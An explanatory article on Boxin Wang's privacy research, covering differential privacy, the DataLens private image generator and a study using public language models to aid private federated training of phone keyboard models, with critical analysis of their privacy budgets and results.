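# Boxin Wang's work on privacy-preserving training and federated learning

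## Who Boxin Wang is and what private training means

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train models on personal data without exposing the people behind it, such as hospital patients or phone owners whose typing improves a keyboard's next-word suggestions. Much of the field relies on two techniques. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data or one record can change the output of a computation. Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices while the raw data stays on each device.

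Boxin Wang is a machine-learning researcher who earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Bo Li. Wang did some of the research for the dissertation, *Towards trustworthy large language models* (2023), during an internship at Google. Wang now works at NVIDIA, the chip maker, on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). Wang is also an equal-contribution author of Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

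Wang's publications on privacy include three papers from 2021 to 2023. Wang wrote *DataLens* (2021), on generating synthetic images under DP, with Fan Wu, Yunhui Long, Luka Rimanic, Ce Zhang and Bo Li. *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?* (2023) came out of the Google internship and appeared at a conference in 2024. Wang's co-authors on it were Bo Li, Zheng Xu, Yuan Cao, Manzil Zaheer, Yibo Jacky Zhang, Sewoong Oh and H. Brendan McMahan, who had led the 2017 paper that introduced federated learning. *DecodingTrust* (2023) includes tests of what OpenAI's GPT models leak. It has nineteen authors, and Wang shares lead authorship with Weixin Chen, Hengzhi Pei, Chulin Xie, Mintong Kang, Chenhui Zhang and Bo Li.

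### What a trained model can give away

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training examples. It usually does a little better on those examples than on similar ones it wasn't trained on, and an attacker can use the difference. In a membership inference attack, the attacker collects data resembling the training set and trains "shadow" models on parts of it. The attacker then compares the shadow models' responses to items inside and outside their own training data, and looks for the same pattern in the target model.

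Learning that someone's record is in a dataset can reveal private information about them, even to an attacker who never sees the record. In *DataLens*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a person who took part in a heart-disease test. Anyone who learns that her record was in the data learns something about her heart.

Memorisation is a more direct leak. A model memorises when it retains specific training items in a form that somebody can extract, as when a language model completes a prompt with a real person's email address. Image generators can leak their training data too, so replacing real pictures with synthetic ones does not by itself protect the originals.

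Removing names doesn't help much either. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Singling people out gets easier as a dataset includes more about each of them, and the datasets used to train modern models include a great deal.

### The definition of differential privacy

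*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes DP as a property of the process that turns data into an output, whether that process computes a table of statistics or trains a model. The process has to involve chance. The simplest example is randomised response, a survey method from 1965. Someone facing a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, a second toss decides the answer. A person whose true answer is yes then says yes three times in four, and a person whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. Hearing "yes" therefore raises the odds that the true answer is yes by only a factor of three, no matter how the listener analyses it.

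The general definition replaces that three with an adjustable number. Take a randomised algorithm M and two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one record or one person. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One participant's presence can make the probability of any result an attacker hopes to see at most e^ε times what it would be without her, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies with D and D′ swapped, so her absence can't raise the probability by more than that either. For the coin-toss survey, δ is zero and e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

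*We Need a Standard* (2025), an interview study on how to report DP guarantees, treats δ as the measure of residual worst-case risk. δ has to be tiny because a process that published one complete record, picked at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at about one in a million, yet would expose somebody every time. The federated study sets δ at one in a million.

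### How to read ε

Because ε is in an exponent, a small increase in it can greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. The table shows this for four values from the first two works, ignoring δ. The third column is for an attacker who initially sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the heart-disease participant is in the data. The last column is for an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-participants.

| ε | Factor e^ε | A belief of 0.1% can rise to at most | Share of true participants the attack can catch, at most |
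|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (*DataLens*) | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 1.77 (federated study) | 5.9 | 0.58% | 5.9% |
| 10 (*DataLens*) | 22,000 | 95.7% | no limit |
| 18.71 (federated study) | over 130 million | 99.999% | no limit |

At an epsilon of 1 or 1.77, the participant has a solid guarantee. At 10, the definition allows an attacker to go from near-ignorance to near-certainty, and at 18.71 it rules out almost nothing she would care about. The federated study describes 1.77 as a tight bound and 18.71 as "slightly loose", which understates how weak the guarantee is at 18.71.

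Researchers still report such values partly because small ones substantially reduce accuracy. Cyffers cites an accuracy of around 90% for the best ordinary model on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against 39.2% for one trained entirely under DP with ε at 8. Researchers also report them because ε bounds the worst case. The inequality has to hold for the least favourable pair of datasets and the most revealing output, even against an attacker who already knows every other record. Real attackers rarely have such favourable conditions. In an audit, researchers attack the training process and measure how much it leaks. This gives a lower bound on the true ε that can be well below the calculated value.

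Cyffers argues from this that people should read ε by its order of magnitude, and that a fairly large value can still protect privacy. Suppose the survey asks for a favourite emoji out of 3,790. For the method to return the true answer 75% of the time, as in the coin-toss survey, ε must be about 9.3, but the recorded answer still has the same one-in-four chance of being false.

The example is weaker if the attacker has already narrowed the choice to two emojis, because a report of one of them then favours it by more than 11,000 to one. Membership inference always involves just two possibilities, that she was in the data or that she was not. A large ε is therefore easier to defend as protection against reconstruction than against membership inference, because reconstruction requires the attacker to find one record among an enormous number of possible ones. Cyffers draws the same distinction.

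Others are more critical of large values of ε. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* relays a warning that machine learning typically reaches acceptable accuracy only when ε is too large for the guarantee to mean much. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the developers of DP, who wrote that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". A model with an ε of 10 may well resist every attack anyone has tried, but the evidence for its safety then comes mostly from those failed attacks rather than from the theorem.

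There is no agreed way to choose ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest deciding how high an attacker's odds may go, then converting that limit into ε. By the table's arithmetic, a hospital that wanted to keep an attacker's belief of 0.1% from rising above 1% would need an ε of about 2.3. A single (ε, δ) pair is also a crude summary. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that noisy training satisfies a whole curve of these pairs at once, and recommends a different one-number summary that follows the curve more closely.

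### Composition and post-processing

If an analyst runs one computation with ε = 1 and another with ε = 2 on the same data, the two results together have an ε of at most 3, and the δs add in the same way. This property is called composition, and it is why researchers speak of a privacy budget, which is the total ε that a training run may use before it must stop.

A privacy guarantee can become meaningless if it ignores composition, the way privacy loss accumulates over repeated use of the data. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a privacy budget of 1 for its first deployment of DP, but the system allowed 16 per day. Simple addition gives a total of 112 for a week of use.

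Training a model involves composition because every step uses the private data again. The federated study uses 1,600 training rounds. If one person's data could enter every round and the privacy losses were simply added, a total budget of ε = 1.77 would leave about 0.001 for each round, and the noise needed to stay within that limit would prevent the model from learning well. Researchers therefore use tighter accounting methods, which rely on random losses over many steps rarely all going in the same direction. These methods can lower the reported ε without changing the algorithm.

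Post-processing the output of a DP process in any way leaves its guarantee intact, as long as nobody goes back to the private data. Attacks on the output are also post-processing, so the bound covers even those not yet invented. *DataLens* depends on this property. Its guarantee applies to the generated images, so other people can train any model on them without weakening it.

DP limits only the difference that one person's data makes, so it does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If a study links a certain blood reading to heart disease, an insurer can apply the finding to everyone with that reading, including a woman who took part in the study. The insurer could have done the same if she had not taken part.

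### One record or one person

The definition does not specify what neighbouring datasets differ by. Under record-level privacy, they differ by one item. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a single transaction or a single row as examples in its entry on *event-level privacy*. Under user-level privacy, they differ by everything that one person contributed. *DataLens* offers record-level privacy, while the federated study offers user-level privacy.

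The two guarantees are the same for someone with a single record. For anyone else, the record-level guarantee weakens with each additional record, because the εs add. If a person has twenty photographs in an image collection and a generator has a record-level ε of 1, the bound on what the generator can reveal about all twenty is an ε of 20, which is looser than the federated study's 18.71. Comparing ε across papers without checking the unit is therefore close to meaningless, and O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* rates the choice of unit as at least as important as the choice of ε.

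*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a dataset of web links from Facebook that protects single actions, such as one user viewing one post. Facebook's researchers chose that unit because user-level protection, which is stronger, would have required significantly more noise.

### One round of federated averaging

User-level privacy is a natural fit for phones because each phone holds many messages from one owner. Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the common way to train a model across phones. In the federated study, a central server starts each round by sampling 100 clients, each of which represents one user's device. Each client downloads the current model, trains it briefly on the text it holds, and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's weights. The text stays with the client. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and starts again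 with a new sample.

For example, three phones might share a model with one weight, which starts at 0.50. After local training the phones hold 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53, so they send the changes +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so the shared weight becomes 0.52.

Keeping the text on the phone limits who handles it, but doesn't guarantee that the updates or the finished model won't reveal it. A simple language model stores an input row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and plain training on a sentence changes these rows only for the words in that sentence. Anyone who can read one phone's update can therefore list words its owner typed. Averaging the updates makes this harder for outsiders, but not for a server that receives each update separately. The finished model can also memorise a rare phrase, just as it could if all the text were stored in one data centre.

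DP provides the missing bound. The basic private version of FedAvg first clips each user's update, scaling it down if it exceeds a fixed size, so that no one person can change the model much. It then adds enough random noise to hide any single clipped update. The federated study uses a later algorithm, DP-FTRL, which follows the same principle.

The point at which noise is added determines whom the bound protects against. A central guarantee covers the models that the server releases and assumes that users trust the server, while a local guarantee covers the message that each phone sends and doesn't require that trust. Cyffers's rule of thumb is that with the same noise on each of n phones, a local ε corresponds to a central ε of roughly ε divided by the square root of n. For 100 phones, a local ε of 17.7 and a central ε of 1.77 can describe the same noise on the same updates.

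## 2021: DataLens and synthetic images with a privacy guarantee

A hospital that cannot share its scans could instead share synthetic ones made by a generator that satisfies DP. DataLens is a method for training such a generator. The main difficulty is that an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and using private data to guide each one consumes privacy budget.

DataLens builds on PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017 for training classifiers. PATE splits the private data into slices and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on a label for each new image, PATE adds random noise to the vote counts, and a student model learns from the winning label. Each record is in only one slice, so it can change only one teacher's vote. When most teachers agree, the noise rarely changes the winner. *Scalable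 Private Learning with PATE* noted that early tests covered only simple classification tasks.

### From one label to 784 pixels

In 2021 most privacy-preserving image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two models against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator also supplies a gradient for each generated image, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would make the image look more real. The generator learns from this gradient.

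An earlier method, PATE-GAN, had teachers label generated images as real or fake, and a student discriminator learned from those labels. The student never trained on a real image, so it learned little if the generator's early images were all obvious fakes. Long, Lin and colleagues (2019) proposed a more direct method, G-PATE, in *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE*. The developer releases only the generator, so only the information that reaches it needs protection. G-PATE's teachers are ordinary discriminators that train on real images without noise, and the method adds noise to the gradients they send to the generator.

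A vote on a label has one outcome, but a vote on the gradient has one for each pixel, and each outcome uses privacy budget. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so a vote on the gradient has 784 outcomes. G-PATE reduces the 784 numbers to 10 by multiplying the gradient by a random matrix. The teachers vote on a range for each of the 10, and G-PATE then expands the winning values back to 784. With ε at 1, a classifier trained on G-PATE's synthetic digits reached 58.8% accuracy with this random projection and 11.4%, close to guessing, without it.

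*G-PATE*, the strongest competing method in the DataLens experiments, is partly Wang's own work. Wang was not an author of the 2019 preprint but is an equal-contribution author of the version that Long, Wang and colleagues published in 2021.

### How TopAgg works

Wang and colleagues argue that random projection adds too much noise to the gradient's direction. Their replacement, TopAgg, keeps a few of the original entries and discards the rest. It processes each synthetic image in five steps:

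1. Each teacher computes its gradient, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, and sets the others to zero.
2. The teacher caps each remaining entry at a small constant, positive or negative, and rescales the entries to lie between −1 and 1.
3. The teacher turns each remaining entry g into a random sign, which is +1 with probability (1 + g)/2 and −1 otherwise. An entry of 0.5 becomes +1 three times in four, so the sign equals g on average.
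4. The aggregator adds up the teachers' signs for each pixel, as votes for brighter or darker, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every total.
5. The aggregator outputs +1 for a pixel whose noisy total is at least βN, where N is the number of teachers and β is a threshold. It outputs −1 if the total is at most −βN, and 0 otherwise.

The method then shifts the synthetic image slightly in the direction of the output, and the generator trains to produce the shifted image.

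### The privacy cost of a query

The noise has to hide the largest change one record can cause. Each record affects one teacher, which in the worst case flips all k of its votes. Each flip changes a pixel's total by 2, so the vector of totals moves by √(k × 2²) = 2√k. If the teacher moved its votes to k different pixels instead, 2k totals would change by 1 each, and the vector would move by only √(2k). The maximum, 2√k, is called the sensitivity.

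To track the cost over many queries, Wang and colleagues use Rényi DP. Ordinary DP limits how much more likely one record can make any output. Rényi DP limits a weighted average of that ratio over all outputs, and a parameter λ, which is greater than 1, sets how heavily the large ratios count. With Gaussian noise, the cost of a query is the squared sensitivity times λ/2σ², which here comes to 2kλ/σ². Costs at the same λ simply add. Converting back to ordinary DP gives the bound in the paper's Theorem 3 for one query:

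ε = 2kλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

After T queries, the first term is T times as large and the second stays the same. The bound holds for every λ, so the developer can use the λ that gives the smallest ε.

For MNIST at ε = 1, Wang and colleagues used 4,000 teachers, k = 200, σ = 5,000, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.00001. Each query has an ε of about 0.027, so simply adding these values would allow about 37 queries. Rényi accounting allows about 1,300. If the teachers voted on all 784 pixels, the same budget would run out after about 330 queries. These counts come from applying the theorem to the published settings and do not appear in the paper.

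Even 1,300 queries are few for training a GAN. Each synthetic image uses one query, and the paper's batch-size rule implies batches of 15, so the generator gets fewer than 90 updates.

In PATE, a bound that depends on the data can often give a lower ε when the teachers agree. Such a bound doesn't help DataLens because, with hundreds of noisy pixels, no single combination of outputs is likely, however well the teachers agree. Wang and colleagues therefore use the bound above, which holds for any dataset.

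### What gets through the noise

The noise in the MNIST run has a standard deviation of 5,000, while the votes of 4,000 teachers can total at most 4,000. Wang and colleagues say the threshold is meant to select only directions with a "high agreement rate among the teacher models". The threshold here is 0.7 × 4,000 = 2,800 votes, and noise alone crosses it more than half the time. The table gives the chance of each outcome for three pixels, again calculated from the published settings.

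| Teachers' votes on the pixel | Correct sign | Wrong sign | Output of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 agree | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| 4,000 votes, split 60–40 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| No votes | no correct sign; 29% each way | – | 42% |

On a single query, a pixel with unanimous support passes the threshold 68% of the time and one with no support passes 58% of the time, so the threshold hardly selects for agreement. The paper's rule is to set β between σ/2N and σ/N, and across that range an unsupported pixel passes between 32% and 62% of the time.

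The generator can still learn, because the outputs lean slightly towards the correct sign and the errors tend to cancel over many queries. The threshold also helps, since setting it to zero lowers MNIST accuracy from 71.2% to 63.6%. This is probably because the threshold discards totals near zero, whose signs are close to random. Discarding them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 13% for weakly supported pixels. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a high threshold as smoothing out noisy entries. Thresholding doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing.

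### Results

Wang and colleagues measured how useful the synthetic images are by training a classifier on them and testing it on real ones. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted by gender or by hair colour) and three classes of scenes from Places365. The face and scene images have 12,288 numbers each. The table compares DataLens with G-PATE and with an ordinary GAN without privacy protection.

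| Dataset (classes) | No privacy | G-PATE, ε = 1 | DataLens, ε = 1 | G-PATE, ε = 10 | DataLens, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 96.5% | 58.1% | 71.2% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 80.3% | 55.7% | 64.8% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| CelebA-Gender (2) | 81.5% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 72.9% |
| CelebA-Hair (3) | 76.8% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Places365 (3) | 74.0% | 34.8% | 43.1% | 38.8% | 48.8% |

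At ε = 1, DataLens leads on every dataset, though its 43.1% on Places365 is only about ten points better than random guessing among three classes. At ε = 10, the lead mostly disappears, and G-PATE is slightly ahead on MNIST. The lead also shrinks when privacy is stricter, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that the method is particularly effective under limited privacy budgets. On MNIST, the lead is 11 points at ε = 0.8, but only 0.2 points at 0.6 and 1.1 points at 0.2, where both methods score under 24%.

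The G-PATE figures in this comparison are slightly lower than the published ones. In the G-PATE paper, Long and colleagues report 58.8% on MNIST and 58.1% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, which cuts the DataLens lead on Fashion-MNIST from 9.1 points to 6.7. But those results rely on a data-dependent privacy bound. With a bound that holds for any dataset, as in DataLens, G-PATE's MNIST score falls to 54.8%, which makes the DataLens lead on MNIST larger than its own table shows.

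The comparison with GS-WGAN, another GAN, is less informative. *GS-WGAN* (2020) reports tests at ε = 10, where the model roughly matches DataLens on MNIST. At ε = 1, the model failed to converge and scored 14.3%.

The synthetic images look poor, but visual quality was not the goal. On MNIST at ε = 1, DataLens scores better than G-PATE on one standard measure of image quality and worse on another.

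Wang and colleagues also tested the method with one component removed at a time. Without top-k, MNIST accuracy at ε = 1 falls to 51.7%, and CelebA-Hair accuracy falls to 33.2%, the level of random guessing. Replacing the random signs with ordinary ones has a much smaller effect, lowering MNIST accuracy by about 4 points.

### Tuning and the convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues chose DataLens's settings by grid search, training with many combinations and comparing the results. The headline 71.2% is the best score in that search, measured on the same test images that the paper uses for its final comparison. Every trial run also used the private data, but the stated ε covers only one run, so a hospital that tuned its generator this way would have a weaker privacy guarantee than it reported.

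Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DPImageBench* that a related practice, picking the downstream classifier by its accuracy on the sensitive test set, breaks DP and inflates the scores. Choosing with synthetic images instead lowered accuracy by 4.48% on average at ε = 1, and choosing with noisy validation results lowered it by 1.33%. DataLens was not one of the twelve methods they tested, but corrections of that size would not erase its 13-point lead on MNIST. That lead does depend on good settings. With 2,000 teachers instead of 4,000, the best score in the search was 58.4%, about the same as G-PATE's.

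The paper also includes a convergence theorem, which bounds how large the gradient can remain after a given number of training steps. The bound reflects a trade-off in choosing k, since a small k discards useful entries and a large k requires more noise. MNIST accuracy in the experiments follows the same pattern, at 58.9% for k = 100, 71.2% for k = 200 and 67.5% for k = 300.

The theorem doesn't prove that DataLens converges, though. It covers gradient descent on a fixed loss, whereas the discriminators in a GAN keep changing as the generator improves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theorem as intuition. The theorem also leaves out the threshold, and its bound is too loose to use for choosing k because it multiplies the error terms by at least the number of pixels plus two, which is 786 for MNIST.

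### Does compression help privacy?

The more general idea in DataLens is that compressing gradients, which engineers already did to save bandwidth, can also reduce the noise that DP requires. Wang and colleagues tested this idea outside GANs by adapting TopAgg to DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model under DP. DP-SGD clips each training example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model. The adapted version keeps the largest gradient entries at their real values, up to a chosen share of the gradient's squared length.

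The gains from compression were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compression raised accuracy from 41.6% to 45.9% at the very strict ε of 0.025, but lowered it from 87.1% to 85.6% at ε = 8. Both results came from privately training only the last layer of a network already trained on public images. On MNIST at ε = 1, accuracy was 95.4% with or without compression.

A further test on MNIST, at ε = 0.1, separated the effect of compression from that of the lower noise it permits. Compression alone reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 83.9%, and lowering the noise then raised it to 85.9%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the gain from lower noise roughly cancels the loss from compression.

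Later theory doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy either. In *SoteriaFL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues analysed federated training in which each client adds noise and then compresses. Compression then saves bandwidth but cannot reduce the noise, and their bound on accuracy gets worse as compression increases. Keeping a random 200 of 784 entries would worsen the bound by a factor of about 2. DataLens compresses first and keeps the largest entries, so this result does not apply to it directly.

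A simpler way to get the same sensitivity is to have the teachers vote on all 784 pixels and give each vote about half the weight. Top-k beats this only if the largest entries carry much more useful information than the rest. That is plausible for images, where many pixels are blank background, but Wang and colleagues do not report the comparison. Their test without top-k therefore can't show how much of the 20-point drop on MNIST comes from losing the selection of entries and how much comes from exhausting the privacy budget sooner.

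### What has overtaken DataLens

In 2021, a developer who wanted only a digit classifier could train one directly with DP-SGD and reach 95.4% accuracy, 24 points higher than with DataLens images. Synthetic images made sense for someone who needed to train many models, or did not yet know which ones they would need.

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) closed that gap on MNIST. At ε = 1, classifiers trained on its synthetic digits reached 95.3% accuracy, against 81.5% for the best earlier method the paper lists, which was ten points above DataLens. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. It trains on a simple prediction error, with no opposing model, so the clipping and noise of DP-SGD disrupt its training less than a GAN's. Dockhorn and colleagues also averaged the error over several noisy copies of each training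 image before clipping, which made each update more accurate without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Recent work has mostly built on diffusion models. DP-FETA, the method in *From Easy to Hard* (2025), first trains the model on a few noisy averages (50 for MNIST), each taken over many private images, and then on the individual images with DP-SGD. In *From Easy to Hard++*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate stage based on textures and edges. Across five datasets at ε = 1, they report 25.7% better image fidelity and 4.1% better usefulness for training classifiers than the best earlier method. The method still uses a GAN to produce images for the intermediate stage.

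The reasoning behind DataLens has held up better than its results. *DPImageBench* found that at an ε of 0.2, adding noise to a compact summary of the images works better than adding it to a model's many weight gradients. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes a newer approach that goes further by turning private images into text captions, making the captions differentially private, and generating new images from them.

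Any such guarantee also depends on the code matching the proof. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) reports an audit that found privacy violations in all six PATE-GAN implementations it examined. Two had a single discriminator and no teachers. One underestimated the sensitivity because it used `^` to compute a power, which Python writes as `**`. Several did not give each teacher a separate slice of the data, so one record could affect more than one vote.

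The audit did not cover DataLens. For MNIST, the instructions that Wang and colleagues released with their code match the paper's settings at ε = 1 but differ slightly at ε = 10, with k = 300 and σ = 800 where the paper has k = 350 and σ = 900. Their comparison used open-source PATE-GAN code, so the ε listed for that baseline may be wrong.

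## 2023–2024: Public language models as an aid to private training on phones

Language models for phone keyboards usually have fewer than 10 million parameters, and the noise that DP requires makes them noticeably less accurate. Large language models predict text far better but do not fit on a phone. Wang and colleagues asked whether a large model trained on public text could help a small one learn from private text. Their paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in the Findings of NAACL in June 2024.

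They used posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as the private data, with each of 342,000 users representing one phone. The public data was the news portion of C4, a large collection of web text. The teacher was LaMDA 2B, a Google dialogue model with 2 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the phone models had.

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of single-layer phone model, an LSTM and a transformer. An LSTM is an older design that processes text in order and keeps a running memory, while a transformer is the design used in large language models. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

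### How DP-FTRL adds noise

The basic private version of federated averaging adds fresh noise in every round. Its strongest privacy guarantees require the server to choose users at random, which is hard with real phones because they take part only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi. DP-FTRL (differentially private "follow the regularised leader") does not need random sampling.

DP-FTRL adds noise to running totals of the updates, since the total so far determines the current model. It builds each total from blocks of consecutive rounds, with lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block. The total after seven rounds, for example, combines blocks of four, two and one, so it contains three doses of noise instead of seven. Over the study's 1,600 rounds, no total contains more than ten doses.

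In return, the noise in each block must be larger, because one user's update can enter up to 11 blocks. Even so, at ε = 1.77, the noise in a running total has a standard deviation of at most 28 times the largest update one user may send, while independent noise with the same guarantee would reach about 106 times that update by the last round. These figures are calculated from the study's settings and do not appear in the paper.

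Each user took part at most once, since 1,600 rounds of 100 users need only 160,000 people. Recomputing ε on that basis gives the paper's values of 1.77 and 18.71. Phone owners in a real system often take part several times, which requires more noise for the same guarantee. As with DataLens, the stated ε covers one training run but not the search for good settings.

### Three forms of help

The simplest aid is a public model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Earlier federated experiments used lists of the most frequent words in users' text, and such lists can leak information. Wang and colleagues used LaMDA's tokenizer, which breaks rare words into pieces and so covered every post. Accuracy improved, especially at ε = 18.71. All the results below use this tokenizer, including those labelled as having no public training.

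The second form of help is distillation, in which a small student learns to imitate a large teacher's predictions. Ordinary training on "she poured a cup of tea" rewards the student only for predicting "tea". A teacher might also give some probability to "coffee" and "water", and the student can learn from those too. Wang and colleagues stored the teacher's ten highest-scoring tokens at each position in the public text, then trained the student to minimise

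L_pub = CE(z_S, y) + β × CE(z_S/t, z_T/t)

CE is cross-entropy, which is lower when the student gives more probability to the target. The first term compares the student's scores, z_S, with the token y that came next in the text, and the second compares them with the teacher's scores, z_T. The temperature t, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, was 1. The weight β was at most 0.1, so the real text counted much more than the teacher's scores.

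The third is distribution matching, which looks for public text that resembles the private text:

1. The server trains the phone model privately for 800 rounds.
2. It scores every public text x by log p_priv(x) + log p_pub(x), the average log-probabilities per token under the half-trained phone model and under LaMDA.
3. It keeps the top-scoring 0.08% of texts.
4. It trains the phone model on those texts, with distillation.
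5. It resumes private training for the remaining 800 rounds.

The selection causes no extra privacy loss because the half-trained model is already a differentially private output, and using it to sort public text is post-processing. The last 800 rounds use private data again, but the privacy budget for all 1,600 rounds covers them.

Public training worked best halfway through private training. On the validation set, the LSTM at ε = 1.77 reached 27.7% accuracy when public training came after 800 rounds, 27.1% after 400 and 26.4% after 1,200. When public training came at the end, accuracy fell to 18.4%, below the 20.5% for a model with no public training, probably because training on news overwrote much of what the model had learned from users.

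### What the public text and the large model each contribute

The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Public training | Share of C4 | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 | Transformer, ε = 18.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.7% | 28.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| At the start | 100% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| At the start, with distillation | 1% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
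| At the start, with distillation | 0.08% | 26.2% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Halfway, random texts | 0.08% | 26.7% | 29.8% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Halfway, random texts, with distillation | 0.08% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| Halfway, matched texts, with distillation | 0.08% | 28.0% | 30.6% | 27.2% | 29.8% |

Public training helps most when privacy is strict. It adds up to 8 points to the LSTM and up to 4 to the transformer at ε = 1.77, but only about 2 to either at ε = 18.71. It also recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the stricter guarantee. The LSTM reaches 28.7% at ε = 1.77 with public training, against 28.9% at ε = 18.71 without it. The 28.9% figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier validation result in the same paper gives only 24.5% for a model without public training at ε = 18.71.

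Most of the gain comes from the public text itself. At ε = 1.77, a random 0.08% of C4, used without a teacher, raises the LSTM from 20.7% to 26.7%, which is 6.0 of the 7.3 points that the whole corpus adds. Distillation on the same random text adds 0.2 to 0.4 points. Matching then adds about 1 point at ε = 1.77 and 0.4 at 18.71.

Much of the benefit of matching comes from the phone model. When Wang and colleagues removed LaMDA's score from the selection, accuracy at ε = 1.77 fell by 0.2 points for the LSTM and 0.5 for the transformer. At ε = 18.71, it fell by 0.1 for the LSTM and rose by 0.35 for the transformer.

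The large model mainly saves time. Training on all of C4 took over a week on one GPU, while distillation on 1% of it took about a day and gave equal or better accuracy in three of the four columns. But the main results include no run on 1% of C4 without a teacher. A model this small may not need the whole corpus even without a teacher, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from LaMDA.

Matching cut public training to a few hours, but that figure appears to exclude the time LaMDA takes to score the entire corpus. Scoring a token with a model of 2 billion parameters takes roughly 100 times as much arithmetic as training a model of 6 million parameters on it. A developer could reuse LaMDA's scores for many phone models, but for a single model, matching may well take more computation than it saves.

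### The theorem behind the selection

Wang and colleagues justify combining the two scores with Theorem 5.1. It treats each score as an estimate of a text's true log-probability among the private users' texts. LaMDA's estimate is off because its training text differs from theirs, and the phone model's is off because of limited data and DP noise. If LaMDA's squared error is d² and the phone model's expected squared error is σ², the average of the two estimates has an expected squared error of

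¼d² + ¼σ²

If both estimates have a squared error of 4, their average has a squared error of 2. If LaMDA's is 4 and the phone model's is 1, the average has an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the phone model alone. Averaging beats both estimates only when the larger squared error is less than three times the smaller. Unequal weights can do better, and in the second case giving LaMDA a weight of one fifth reduces the error to 0.8. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future work.

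The theorem assumes that the phone model's estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples of users and noise. The estimate from a tiny model halfway through noisy training is probably biased. If both models consistently overrate a text by 2, their average also overrates it by 2, and the squared error stays at 4.

The algorithm also departs from the theorem, which is about estimating probabilities, by keeping only the texts with the highest scores. These are the most predictable texts and may not be representative of what users write. Wang and colleagues present the analysis as the intuition behind their rule. The experiments fit it loosely, since LaMDA's score helps when the phone model is noisy and has no consistent effect when it is not.

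### The objection to "public" data

The DP guarantee in the federated study covers the Stack Overflow users but not people who appear in C4 or in LaMDA's training data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that it is misleading to call a model private when the guarantee excludes its public training data, because people often post text online for one purpose, or have it posted without their knowledge. One of their examples is a man whose phone number OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised from a document he sent to the government. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε at 0.1 and advertise the result as private, even though the model could still reveal his number.

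Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done by the original posting. They compare it to someone who gathers scattered personal details and publishes them in one place, which does harm even if every detail was already available. They also doubt that it would work for developers to explain which data the guarantee covers, since people already struggle to understand DP without having to distinguish two classes of data. They suggest, among other things, pre-training on carefully curated text or on text whose owners have agreed to its use.

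Tramèr and colleagues also warn that large models can reduce privacy by forcing people to send their data to a cloud service. They recommend research on distilling large models into small ones. The federated study largely avoids the privacy problem because LaMDA stays on the server and processes only public text, while the finished model runs on the phone.

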